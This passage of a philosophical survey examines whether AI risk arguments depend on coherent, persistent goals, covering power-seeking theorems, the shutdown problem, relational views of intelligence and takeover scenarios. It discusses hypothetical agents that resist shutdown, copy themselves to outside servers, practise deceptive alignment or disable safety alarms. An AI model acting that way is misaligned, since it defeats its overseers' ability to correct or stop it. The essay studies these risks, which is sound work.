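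- She leans towards actions that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, she takes today's only if she likes it best of the ten.
- In many simple cases, she leans towards keeping her present desires. Suppose that changing them would make her choose *a*, while keeping them would let her choose between *a* and *b*. She then compares one outcome with the better of two, as in the shutdown case.

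None of these biases directly favours survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. The bias towards later choices favours roulette. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom pick either.

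In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original thesis. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and measures their power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes that they can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will run some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as such a gain in power, because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, and a surviving one could usually obtain roughly the same lottery by doing nothing.

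Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first power and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is content with only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

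An agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power is easier to predict, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. One agent's power also does not always come at another's expense. If a group of friends would each go along with any suggestion for dinner, every one of them has absolute power over the menu. Agents' power conflicts when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

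Tarsney's results concern agents that are certain their goals will not change. The results therefore assume persistent goals as well as consistent preferences, and the argument may fail for agents that lack either.

### A goal that lasts for one task

Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay the milk. Goal Realization fails here for most of Bostrom's means, so the two stronger claims, which depend on it, are unsupported.

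The same thing happens whenever an investment cannot pay for itself in time. Suppose that acquiring more computers costs an agent one day's work and then raises its output by a tenth. It needs ten more days to break even, so an agent whose task ends in five days should not bother. In Turner's model, a low discount rate has a similar effect. Suppose the agent must spend one step in a corridor before it reaches A or B, and every reward, including the corridor's, is an independent draw between 0 and 1. The probability that staying on is best is then

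P(stay on) = 1/2 + γ/6.

This equals two thirds when γ is 1. When γ is 0, the agent only compares Off with the corridor and is equally likely to prefer either.

Survival is harder to remove than the other means. Sia cannot deliver the milk if someone shuts her down on the way to the shop, so she has some reason to avoid shutdown until she has delivered it, but none afterwards.

Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that language models have no motive for self-preservation because their goals come from users' prompts and not from a drive of their own. But Omohundro's argument never relied on such a drive. An agent has the same reason to keep running for as long as it pursues a goal, whether or not the goal came from a prompt. Heylighen also argues that no physical computer could evaluate every outcome that a realistic utility function would have to cover,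 and that this rules out instrumental convergence. Yet an agent doesn't need to evaluate every possible future to recognise that it will not finish a job after being shut down.

A single task can also be enormous. A system trying to cure cancer would have no goal left once it succeeded, but laboratories, money and freedom from interference would help it in the meantime. How much power helps depends more on the task's size and the time allowed than on whether the goal persists after the task is done. For a task this large, Goal Realization still holds and the step to Goal Pursuit is as strong as before. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit loses one source of support, because the agent has no reason to keep people disempowered once it has finished. Any permanent loss of control would have to come from damage done during the task.

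### A goal that holds in one setting

Suppose an agent tries to get containers delivered on time whenever its prompt describes a freight yard, and pursues something else under other prompts. In the freight yard setting, more cranes and computers still help with deliveries, so Goal Realization holds. Goal Realization weakens if the setting may soon change. If γ is the probability that the goal will still apply at the next step, a one-in-five chance of change at each step (γ = 0.8) lowers the probability that staying on is best from 67% to about 63% in the corridor case.

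The agent might try to prevent the change, for example by stopping a manager from editing its prompt. Whether it has reason to preserve its goal in this way is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that abandons its goal does not fail to take the means to that goal, because it no longer has the goal by the time the goal goes unmet.

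One critic of Southan, Ward and Semler gives the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. On their view, she can leave the button alone without ever being instrumentally irrational. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knowingly makes sure there won't be one.

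Another exchange in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* shows what the disagreement turns on. An agent can rank possible futures in two ways:

- by its present goal throughout: Σ V₀(sₜ)
- by whatever goal it has at each moment: Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ scores states by the goal the agent has now, and Vₜ scores them by the goal it will have then. The first kind of agent has reason to protect its goal. The second has none, though the commenter noted that it would want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. The commenter expects developers to build the first kind, because humans are roughly like that and current systems seem to be too. Southan called this plausible and said the paper's target was narrow. The paper argues only that instrumental rationality alone does not require agents to keep their goals, and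 it makes no prediction about what they will do.

Goal Pursuit still holds for a freight agent of the first kind, which would also try to control its own setting. An agent of the second kind, or one that just wants to follow its current instructions, will let the manager edit the prompt. The step to catastrophe is weaker in both cases, because a long campaign for power would normally pass through many settings, and whatever the agent gained in one might serve a different goal in the next. That protection disappears if the agent stays in the same setting throughout, or gains enough power early on to stop anyone from changing it.

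Dependence on the setting could also make an agent easier to shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to stop people pressing its shutdown button whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if they don't. One assumption is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button in itself. Thorstad notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that some natural responses deny this assumption. He also describes his dog, which drops something it would rather eat when he asks it to. An agent whose preferences changed in a similar way when someone asked it to stop might shut down willingly, although it would otherwise prefer to carry on.

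### Goals that compete

An agent may also have several goals at once. Goal Realization still holds, because it concerns goals one at a time, and money helps with each. But Goal Pursuit no longer follows automatically from it, since a means that serves one goal may damage another. Thorstad argues that predictions then require assumptions about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them. He adds that an existential catastrophe would set back many final goals, including any that involve human welfare.

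Suppose the freight agent values each punctual delivery at 1 and seriously harming someone at −50. If taking over a rival's cranes would bring 30 extra deliveries but cause one such harm, the agent leaves them alone. If it would bring 60, the agent takes them over. When the value of deliveries adds up without limit, a large enough gain will always outweigh a fixed penalty. But if all the deliveries together can never be worth more than 40, no number of them will outweigh the harm. Whether competing goals restrain an agent therefore depends on how much it could gain and how the value of those gains adds up, as well as on whether it cares about people at all.

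Competition among an agent's goals does little to discourage it from seeking forms of power that serve all of them. Tarsney's result about positions that extend an agent's range in every direction applies to any fixed mixture of goals that a utility function can represent. An agent balancing punctual deliveries against low fuel bills would still want more computing power if it were cheap and harmed nobody. Goal Pursuit can therefore hold for cheap and harmless means while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fails.

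An agent could also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney observes that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect this aversion than an intrinsic attraction to power. Developers know more because they choose the training, but they still have to find out whether the aversion it produces is strong enough to deter the agent when it has the most to gain from seeking power.

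## The philosophical case that capability belongs to an agent in its setting

The arguments about power-seeking focus on what an agent wants, and they mostly assume that a system that plans well in one setting will plan well in others. Some philosophers and AI researchers reject this assumption. They hold a relational view, on which skill belongs to an agent together with its setting, so it makes no sense to ask how capable the agent is on its own. If they are right, a model has no single competence that it carries from one domain to the next, and unity of capability fails.

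### Intelligence as a disposition

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a property that shows itself under certain conditions, as a glass's fragility does when someone strikes it. They do not identify intelligence with a mechanism, because people with very different brains, or a person and a neural network, may be equally intelligent at some task. Dispositions also come in degrees. Someone who makes bad pancakes still has some disposition to make pancakes, whereas a rock has no disposition to play tennis.

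Barack and Jaegle attribute a disposition to the smallest system that would respond. A battery, a wire and a socket together will light any bulb that someone screws in. The battery produces current, the wire conducts it, and the socket passes it on, but no one or two of them would light the bulb, so the disposition belongs to all three together.

Barack and Jaegle's test for whether someone has identified the right system relies on the idea of a fink, which is something that stops a disposition from showing itself. A wire is disposed to conduct electricity, for example, but someone could prevent it from doing so by rigging it to short-circuit whenever it touches a battery. An autofink would be a system that is its own fink. It would have a disposition and yet, as it actually is, fail to respond. Barack and Jaegle argue that autofinks are impossible, so any system disposed to respond to a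 stimulus would, as it actually is, respond to it. If a proposed system would fail at a task even without outside interference, then either it lacks the disposition or someone has drawn its boundary in the wrong place. A battery and socket fail this test until the wire is added.

They apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto wants to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. He turns at random, avoiding the traffic and the river, and eventually gets there because the streets form a regular grid. Notto has a notebook of directions and arrives much sooner, but without it he would do no better than Otto. Wotto is hiking in the woods and has lost his phone. The woods have no grid, and he cannot use the cues they do offer, so he never finds his car.

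The men have the same impairment, but their results differ because their surroundings do. Barack and Jaegle therefore count the notebook and the street grid as parts of the system that navigates. They generalise this to every agent. They argue that no agent can perform tasks without various features of its setting, so any agent considered alone fails the test, and intelligence must belong to agents in their settings.

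### Why strictly general AI would be impossible

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is context-bound, because an agent's performance usually collapses outside the setting it is adapted to. They compare Fred, a prehistoric master of stone axes, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George is often inattentive, yet he makes better tools than Fred. He would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test, but he would fail in Fred's world.

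Intelligence is also specific to particular tasks. A mathematics exam with a calculator requires different skills from the same exam without one, so changing the setting can change the task. Even a benchmark that averages scores over hundreds of tasks only measures performance on another particular task, getting a high average.

Finally, intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that no single scale ranks agents across settings and tasks. Suppose agent A scores 1 on one test and 0 on a second, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. They tie if the tests count equally, but A wins if the first test counts for 60% and loses if it counts for 40%.

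Barack and Jaegle conclude from this that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. One objection is that someone might build a system that beats the smartest human at everything humans now do. They reply that such a system would require technology and infrastructure that do not yet exist, and that people would be living with these too. The system should therefore be compared with people in that new setting, whose abilities it may extend, as the factory extends George's.

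This reply works only while the machines obey George's buttons. A system that resisted people would no longer be one of their tools, and they would have to manage with whatever else their setting offered. The reply is also only about whether "general" is the right word for the objector's system, which could still be built. Barack and Jaegle make no claim about whether AI could disempower people.

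### Whether one scale can rank minds

The dispute over a single scale divides AI researchers more widely. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a spectrum between two positions. Intelligence realists think that intelligence is one universal capacity, which scientists can discover and use to compare systems. Intelligence pluralists think that there are many capacities, each tied to its setting, with no common measure. A well-known realist definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives an agent π the score

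Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ).

The sum is over environments μ, V is the agent's expected performance in each, and w is that environment's weight. Pluralists deny that any way of choosing the weights is neutral.

Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked. This method suits a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks work better. Realists argue that ants and people both approximate a solution to the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists respond that this problem exists only in the analyst's description, because the ant and the person are different agents doing different things.

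Definitions of general AI involve similar choices about what to count. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) note that OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, which leaves out other work that people value. Another definition excludes physical tasks, whereas Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposed test requires a machine to make coffee in an ordinary American home.

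In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) keep the idea of general intelligence but reject the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. That range has so many dimensions that any formula for a total score would be arbitrary. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than humans at some things and worse at others, with errors that few humans would make. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle might still be excellent at classifying images, just as people who are fooled by optical illusions are not necessarily stupid.

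Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that people with too narrow an idea of intelligence may miss signs of a highly intelligent system whose patterns of thinking are unfamiliar. They endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's point that AI need not resemble humans before it surpasses them in important ways. Carlsmith's argument requires superhuman skill only at some set of tasks, so it does not need a single scale of intelligence.

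Oldenburg and colleagues argue that the two conceptions of intelligence lead to different fears. Realists tend to worry about a superintelligence with unified goals, and favour general alignment methods and regulation based on capability. Pluralists tend to worry about separate harms, such as biased criminal-justice software, lost jobs and misinformation, and favour rules for each application. But someone could be a realist without expecting unified goals, because a single ability can be used for any number of goals.

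### Plural minds and relational agency

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the relational view to risk most directly. They call the picture of a single machine mind rising to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that great advances in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. One of their examples is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run. They conclude that policies built on the single-mind picture aim to prevent something that may never exist. They would put more effort into building institutions for AI agents, with defined roles like those of judge and jury, and would have governments use AI systems to check companies' AI systems.

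Evans and colleagues draw part of their evidence from how language models reason. When developers train models to reason by rewarding only correct answers, the models' written reasoning increasingly resembles a conversation in which speakers with different perspectives question and check one another. Evans and colleagues report experiments in which they prompted and amplified this pattern, and they credit it with the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. But a person can also argue both sides of a question before deciding. A debate about how to solve a problem is compatible with a single aim, and these debates end in one answer.

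Social organisation can also produce unified action. Evans and colleagues themselves compare groups of agents to corporations and states, which act in ways that no individual member fully controls. Their account therefore replaces one mind with many, but it does not show that a group of agents would be safe, and interacting systems may carry risks of their own.

Agency, like intelligence, may be relational. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give one another, tied to holding each other accountable. In one study they cite, some people who talked with a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. They stress the danger that companies will escape blame by attributing failures to their "agents". They want regulators to license AI systems to act and to assign responsibility for those systems' actions,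 much as California has granted and revoked permission for driverless cars.

They also criticise experiments on deception in which the prompt tells a model that it wants to achieve some result. Such a prompt already treats the model as an agent obliged to follow instructions, so the outcome is weak evidence that the model has a motive of its own. This is a fair objection to that design, but it matters less to the question of what a system can do, because a program can empty a bank account whether or not anyone holds the program accountable.

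Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a related conclusion from reinforcement learning. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. Each condition, they argue, depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame:

- Boundary: a person's stick may count as part of the person or of the surroundings.
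- Source of action: whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables an observer puts in the causal model.
- Goal: a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could count as having the goal of 20°C.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically, leave a formal proof to later work, and make no claim about risk. Their thermostat raises the same difficulty as Shah's twitching robot. But dependence on a frame does not make every question about an agent arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet observers in every frame agree on whether two trains collide. Similarly, people who disagree about where a freight company's AI system ends can still agree on whether the company has lost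 control of its cranes.

### Where the agent ends

Barack and Jaegle raise a serious difficulty for their own argument, which they call the problem of external grounds. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. Why should a notebook or a street grid be part of the system that navigates? The autofink test cannot settle this, because it identifies everything a task requires without separating the system's parts from the things it only uses.

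They add a specificity condition. Something counts as part of the intelligent system only if it belongs to the smallest system that passes the test and is not present across different types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he would also need it to play tennis or do mathematics, so oxygen is a supply rather than part of the system. The agent is also present across tasks, but they exempt it by taking it as given. They accept that their two conditions will not settle every case.

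The condition has an awkward result for general-purpose AI, because the more kinds of work a single set of tools supports, the more of the competence belongs to the agent. Suppose a freight company's office assistant uses the same chips, electricity, web browser and programming tools to draft contracts, write code and plan journeys. Because it uses them for every task, they count as supplies, like oxygen. Only items it needs for one kind of work, such as a customs database, would count with the assistant as parts of the intelligent system.

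The test also depends on how one describes the occasion for acting. When Barack and Jaegle first apply it to Otto, he passes on his own, because they ask what he would do if someone placed him in Manhattan. He fails only when they treat Manhattan as a missing part. Saying that Otto-in-Manhattan is disposed to navigate predicts the same behaviour as saying that Otto is disposed to navigate when he is in Manhattan. For the risk argument, the range of settings in which a system performs well matters more than which description is correct.

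### Carrying a setting or building a new one

An AI system's dependence on its setting protects people less if the system can take the setting with it. Notto can carry his notebook anywhere in Manhattan, and much of a software agent's setting is equally portable. Its instructions, stored notes and many of its tools are files, which someone can copy to another computer along with the model. Evans and colleagues describe agents that start new copies of themselves, give each a part of the task and then combine the results.

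Other parts of a setting are harder to move. If the freight company's assistant copied itself to an outside server, it could take its route data and programs, but not the company's permission to use the port or the crane operators' willingness to follow its instructions. It would also need chips and electricity there. People who control these things can limit what the assistant does even if they cannot change its goals.

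An agent might also rebuild what it lost. Barack and Jaegle accept that agents reshape their settings, as beavers do by building dams, but point out that they always do so within a setting that makes it possible. Wotto could navigate again if he found his phone, but looking for it in the woods is itself a navigation task. An AI system would have the same problem if it needed its lost tools to replace them, but not if it kept enough skill, or enough access to other people's tools, to obtain the rest step by step.

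Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. People still visit the deep sea and outer space because they build submarines and spacecraft that preserve the conditions they need. Because people depend on a narrow range of conditions, they have a reason to control those conditions.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system with a goal. If it can do its work only with certain tools, data and permissions, securing these will help with almost any goal it might have. The relational view therefore supports part of instrumental convergence, because many of the resources that Bostrom expected agents to seek are parts of a setting. The view also implies that success is less certain, because an agent that depends on more things has more ways to fail.

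### Who prevails at a task

The risk argument can hold even if incommensurability rules out ranking humans and AI systems by overall intelligence, because the argument depends only on who would prevail in particular contests, such as one over money, computers or control of a port. Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons of this kind, in the form "A-in-X is better than B-in-Y at task I". For example, a chess program can beat almost everyone at chess even if it could not find its way to city hall.

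Some comparisons across many tasks also remain valid. Suppose a system scores 0.9 and 0.6 on two tests and a person scores 0.5 on both. The system comes out ahead however the tests are weighted. The weights affect who comes out ahead only when each side is better at something, and in a contest the situation partly determines which abilities count. For example, in a contest over a company's bank account, the system's inability to make coffee is unlikely to help the company.

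Oldenburg and colleagues note that pluralism may leave little use for the word "intelligence", since every species that survives is intelligent in its own niche. They suggest pluralists could instead ask about properties such as how dangerous one agent is to others. Danger is a relation between particular agents, so a pluralist can take the risk of disempowerment seriously without believing in a universal scale of intelligence.

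On the relational view, it would be a mistake to assess a contest by comparing a model with an unaided person, because people have the support of laws, institutions, colleagues and other AI systems. A model that writes better plans than any manager might still lose to a company that can cut off its power. And a model that seems harmless in a test with no tools might be much more capable with money and an internet connection. A test in one setting is therefore weak evidence of safety in another, which supports Carlsmith's premise of Alignment Difficulty.

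### What competence at many goals requires

A mathematical result limits how far an agent's competence can depend on its surroundings. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could respond to its surroundings without representing them internally. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must represent its surroundings internally.

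Their environments are Markov decision processes, like those in the power-seeking theorem but without rewards, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is a policy that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the crane and then gripping a container, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

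Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and observe its choices can work out the environment's probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a crane grips a container on 70% of attempts and δ is 0.1. The estimate is then within about 0.07 of the truth for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and within about 0.007 at depth 10,001. The bound is less informative about rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the possible error at depth 101 is almost five times the probability.

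In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal is to try the crane 100 times and succeed at most *r* times, and the other is to succeed more than *r* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If *r* is 20, an agent that always makes the best choice picks "more than 20", and if *r* is 90, it picks "at most 90". It switches when *r* reaches 70, which shows that the crane works about 70% of the time. The agent could not choose well for every *r* unless its policy contained this information.

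The proof does not assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility, but it does assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough. For agents that randomise, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two crane goals would succeed half the time while knowing nothing about the crane.

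Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A second theorem shows that the first does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. These agents must know which action is best now, but their choices need not reveal any of the probabilities.

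These results support a limited unity of capability. An agent that can achieve many different goals in one environment must draw on shared knowledge of how that environment works, so it cannot be just a collection of unrelated tricks. But this knowledge covers only that environment. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to a changed environment requires additional knowledge of what causes what. An agent could therefore achieve every goal in one freight yard and fail in another, as the relational view predicts. Experiments on transfer are needed to determine whether skills move between domains.

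The theorem does not support the idea that the agent has a single goal of its own. The goal is an input that the person making the request can change at any time. The proof depends on this, because the agent reveals its knowledge by pursuing "at most *r*" in one case and "more than *r*" in another. A system that always moved containers, whatever the request, would fail at goals that required an idle yard, so it would not be competent in the theorem's sense.

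Shared knowledge could still make a bad goal more dangerous. If a system's environment includes people who can switch it off, an accurate model of that environment may cover what would happen if the system stopped them. This is close to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy encodes such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Competence at requested goals doesn't rule out a further goal, so only evidence about a system's behaviour across settings can show whether any goal persists.

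## How much coherence each risk argument needs

Arguments for AI risk differ in how much coherence they require. Evidence that a model's goals change with its prompt could defeat an argument about one scheming system but leave an argument about lost jobs untouched. Five of the main arguments compare as follows, where "partly" means that an argument needs the property only within the stated limit:

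| Argument | Unity of capability | Consistency of preference | Persistence of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one system with a lasting goal | Mostly: one system needs many skills | Partly: its drives must agree on taking control | Yes: from its first preparations until it has control |
| Carlsmith's case | No: several programs can form one planner | Partly: in the situations where it seeks power | Partly: long enough to gain power and keep it |
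| Harm from a goal held for one task | Partly: as broad as the task | Partly: during the task | Partly: until the task ends |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No: different systems can do different jobs | No | No: companies and states supply it |
| Accidents by erratic systems | No | No | No |

### One system with a lasting goal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a takeover by a single system in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). They expect such a system to steer towards something that people would find pointless, and to kill everyone as a side effect. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean only that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating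 obstacles and adapting to change, whether or not it has feelings (*Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website).

A takeover would require skill at hacking, persuasion, engineering and much else. One system could in principle have each of these as a separate skill, but then there would be little reason to expect it to have abilities that its developers had not trained. Yudkowsky and Soares expect broad ability because flexible planning works better than memorised rules. In *The Road to Wanting*, they compare a driver who memorises the turns on one route with a driver who learns the street map and can plan any route.

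Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an experiment by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. While a wasp was inside inspecting its burrow, Fabre moved the cricket it had caught a few inches away from the entrance. The wasp dragged the cricket back and inspected the burrow again, forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that both evolution and AI training favour flexibility because it overcomes a wider range of obstacles. This supports unity of capability, although some knowledge, such as a street map of one city, is useful only in a particular context.

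Grace doubts that broad skill would be enough. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's discoveries and from institutions that let him use them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as von Neumann working on it. She argues that a system somewhat smarter than a person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society, especially if people deny it money and authority. But she guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so a large number of them could still be formidable.

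The takeover argument requires much less consistency than skill. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts without any understanding of winter, and left humans with many contradictory urges. They expect AI systems to end up with a similar mix of conflicting drives. For a takeover, these drives need to be consistent only in favoring taking control over leaving people in charge. Suppose an agent could use a port in three ways, and prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. It also prefers all three to leaving the port with its owners. No utility function fits these preferences, but the agent still has a reason to seize the port. The inconsistency would protect the owners only if it made the agent waste so much effort that the attempt failed.

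Persistence is harder to leave out of a risk argument. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, identifies an implicit premise that nobody can soon build superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The reviewer finds barely any argument for this premise in the book.

The argument that an AI might hide its goal requires even more coherence, because the goal must exist during training, lead the system to behave well there, and persist after deployment. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely entirely on this argument. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that whatever makes an AI seem friendly in training will probably not keep it friendly once it has matured and invented new technology. Such a system could acquire its goal late and have nothing to hide before then, but it would still have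 to keep the goal throughout the takeover.

### Why critics doubt that goals will last

The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* most directly challenges the assumption that an AI's goals persist across prompts, though it accepts that future AI systems will have goals in an ordinary sense. Suppose scientists train a rat to walk three steps to a lever and press it, then move the rat six steps away. If the rat now walks six steps, it makes sense to treat it as having a goal, but this shows only that it pursues food in that laboratory. A language model could likewise overcome obstacles to whatever its prompt requests without pursuing anything across prompts.

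The usual takeover stories assume something stronger, which the essay names Consequentialist Planning. On this assumption, training by default produces a system that prefers certain outcomes in every context, cares about them beyond the end of the current training episode, and chooses its actions in order to bring them about. The essay finds this assumption in two stories:

- Deceptive alignment: the system behaves well in training only because this serves a long-term goal that its developers did not intend.
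- Reward maximisation: the system comes to value reward itself, and takes control after deployment in order to secure more of it.

Deceptive alignment needs the coherent-agent assumption because the system must have a goal beyond training that makes pretending to be aligned worthwhile. Reward maximisation also needs it. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses, and it has no clear meaning once training is over, so the system would have to extend the idea to something in the wider world, such as a number stored in a particular data centre, and then pursue that in every context.

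The essay argues that defenders of these stories often establish only the weaker of two claims, where *e* is an episode and *o* an outcome:

- ∀e ∃o: in every episode, the system pursues some outcome.
- ∃o ∀e: there is one outcome that the system pursues in every episode.

A goal can be long-term without persisting across settings. For example, an assistant might make sure in one session that its user is on time for a meeting next Thursday, and investigate a scientific question in another. Its goal for the meeting extends beyond the episode but doesn't carry over to the other session, so the assistant satisfies the first claim but not the second.

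One argument for deceptive alignment relies on counting possible goals. Many long-term goals would give a system a reason to behave well in training, but only a few amount to wanting what people want, so a deceptive system seems more likely. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* responds with Quintin Pope's parody of this argument. An image generator could draw any of countless llamas in its early stages and erase them before producing the requested picture, but nobody expects it to. The number of possible llamas is irrelevant without some reason to expect any llamas, and the same is true of long-term goals.

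Grace treats coherence as a matter of degree, on a spectrum that runs from a thermostat to a system that would buy research, influence culture and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Systems towards the lower end can be useful without looking for every possible route to their goals. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would not tend to find strange new ways of keeping the house tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

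Grace accepts that buyers want systems that can work out for themselves how to reach an objective. But if extreme goal-directedness is as dangerous as the risk argument implies, it should also cause smaller, harmful surprises, which give buyers a reason to want less of it. Employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who helps the company succeed in unforeseen ways. An AI system might therefore forecast sales and plan strategy for Walmart without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains.

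Self-correction might not produce coherence either. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and lowers their value to that of pears. It now prefers bananas to both oranges and pears, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failed corrections are rarer than successful ones, but does not know.

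These critics show that a step is missing from the usual stories, but not that training will fail to produce lasting goals. Developers could also give a system a lasting goal deliberately. A company that wants an AI system to manage its supply chain for a year has to keep it working towards the same goal, either through training or by including an instruction in every prompt.

### Whether reliable success is enough

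Soares replies to the critics in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He argues that completing long, difficult projects requires a system to keep steering towards a result as obstacles arise, and that this is already wanting in the behavioural sense. The obstacles may include people who object to the result. Soares adds that the system need not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Early humans behaved as though they wanted as many descendants as possible, but the invention of birth control revealed that they had wanted other things.

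On this view, a system that reliably achieves hard outcomes is dangerous whether or not its aims fit together. Suppose an agent wins a contract by breaking into a rival's computers, and the next day clears a backlog of ships by disabling the port's safety alarms. Both actions are dangerous, even though they serve no common purpose.

The reply succeeds against anyone who treats inconsistent aims as a guarantee of safety, but it is weaker on persistence. The agent must stay focused on the contract until it wins it, but we can't infer from this what it will pursue afterward. The difference between persisting within a task and persisting across tasks shrinks as tasks get longer, because an agent that can work on one project for a year has time to do much of what a lasting goal would make possible. The reply still doesn't explain why the project would be, or would require, taking power from people.

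### Carlsmith's planners

Carlsmith's argument avoids several of these objections because he defines planning broadly enough to include a system that plans only when someone gives it a task, or only for a single action.

Grace's tidying robot raises the question of whether a collection of rules could plan. Carlsmith contrasts pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which looks like a simple reflex, with planning a trip to New York. He points out that all complex thought consists of many much simpler steps, so building a system out of rules or heuristics does not settle whether it plans. That depends on how flexible the whole system is. A robot that raises its arms in the kitchen even when someone is standing in the way is not planning. If its rules let it predict what would happen and choose another route, it would be much closer to planning, and it would not need unity of capability.

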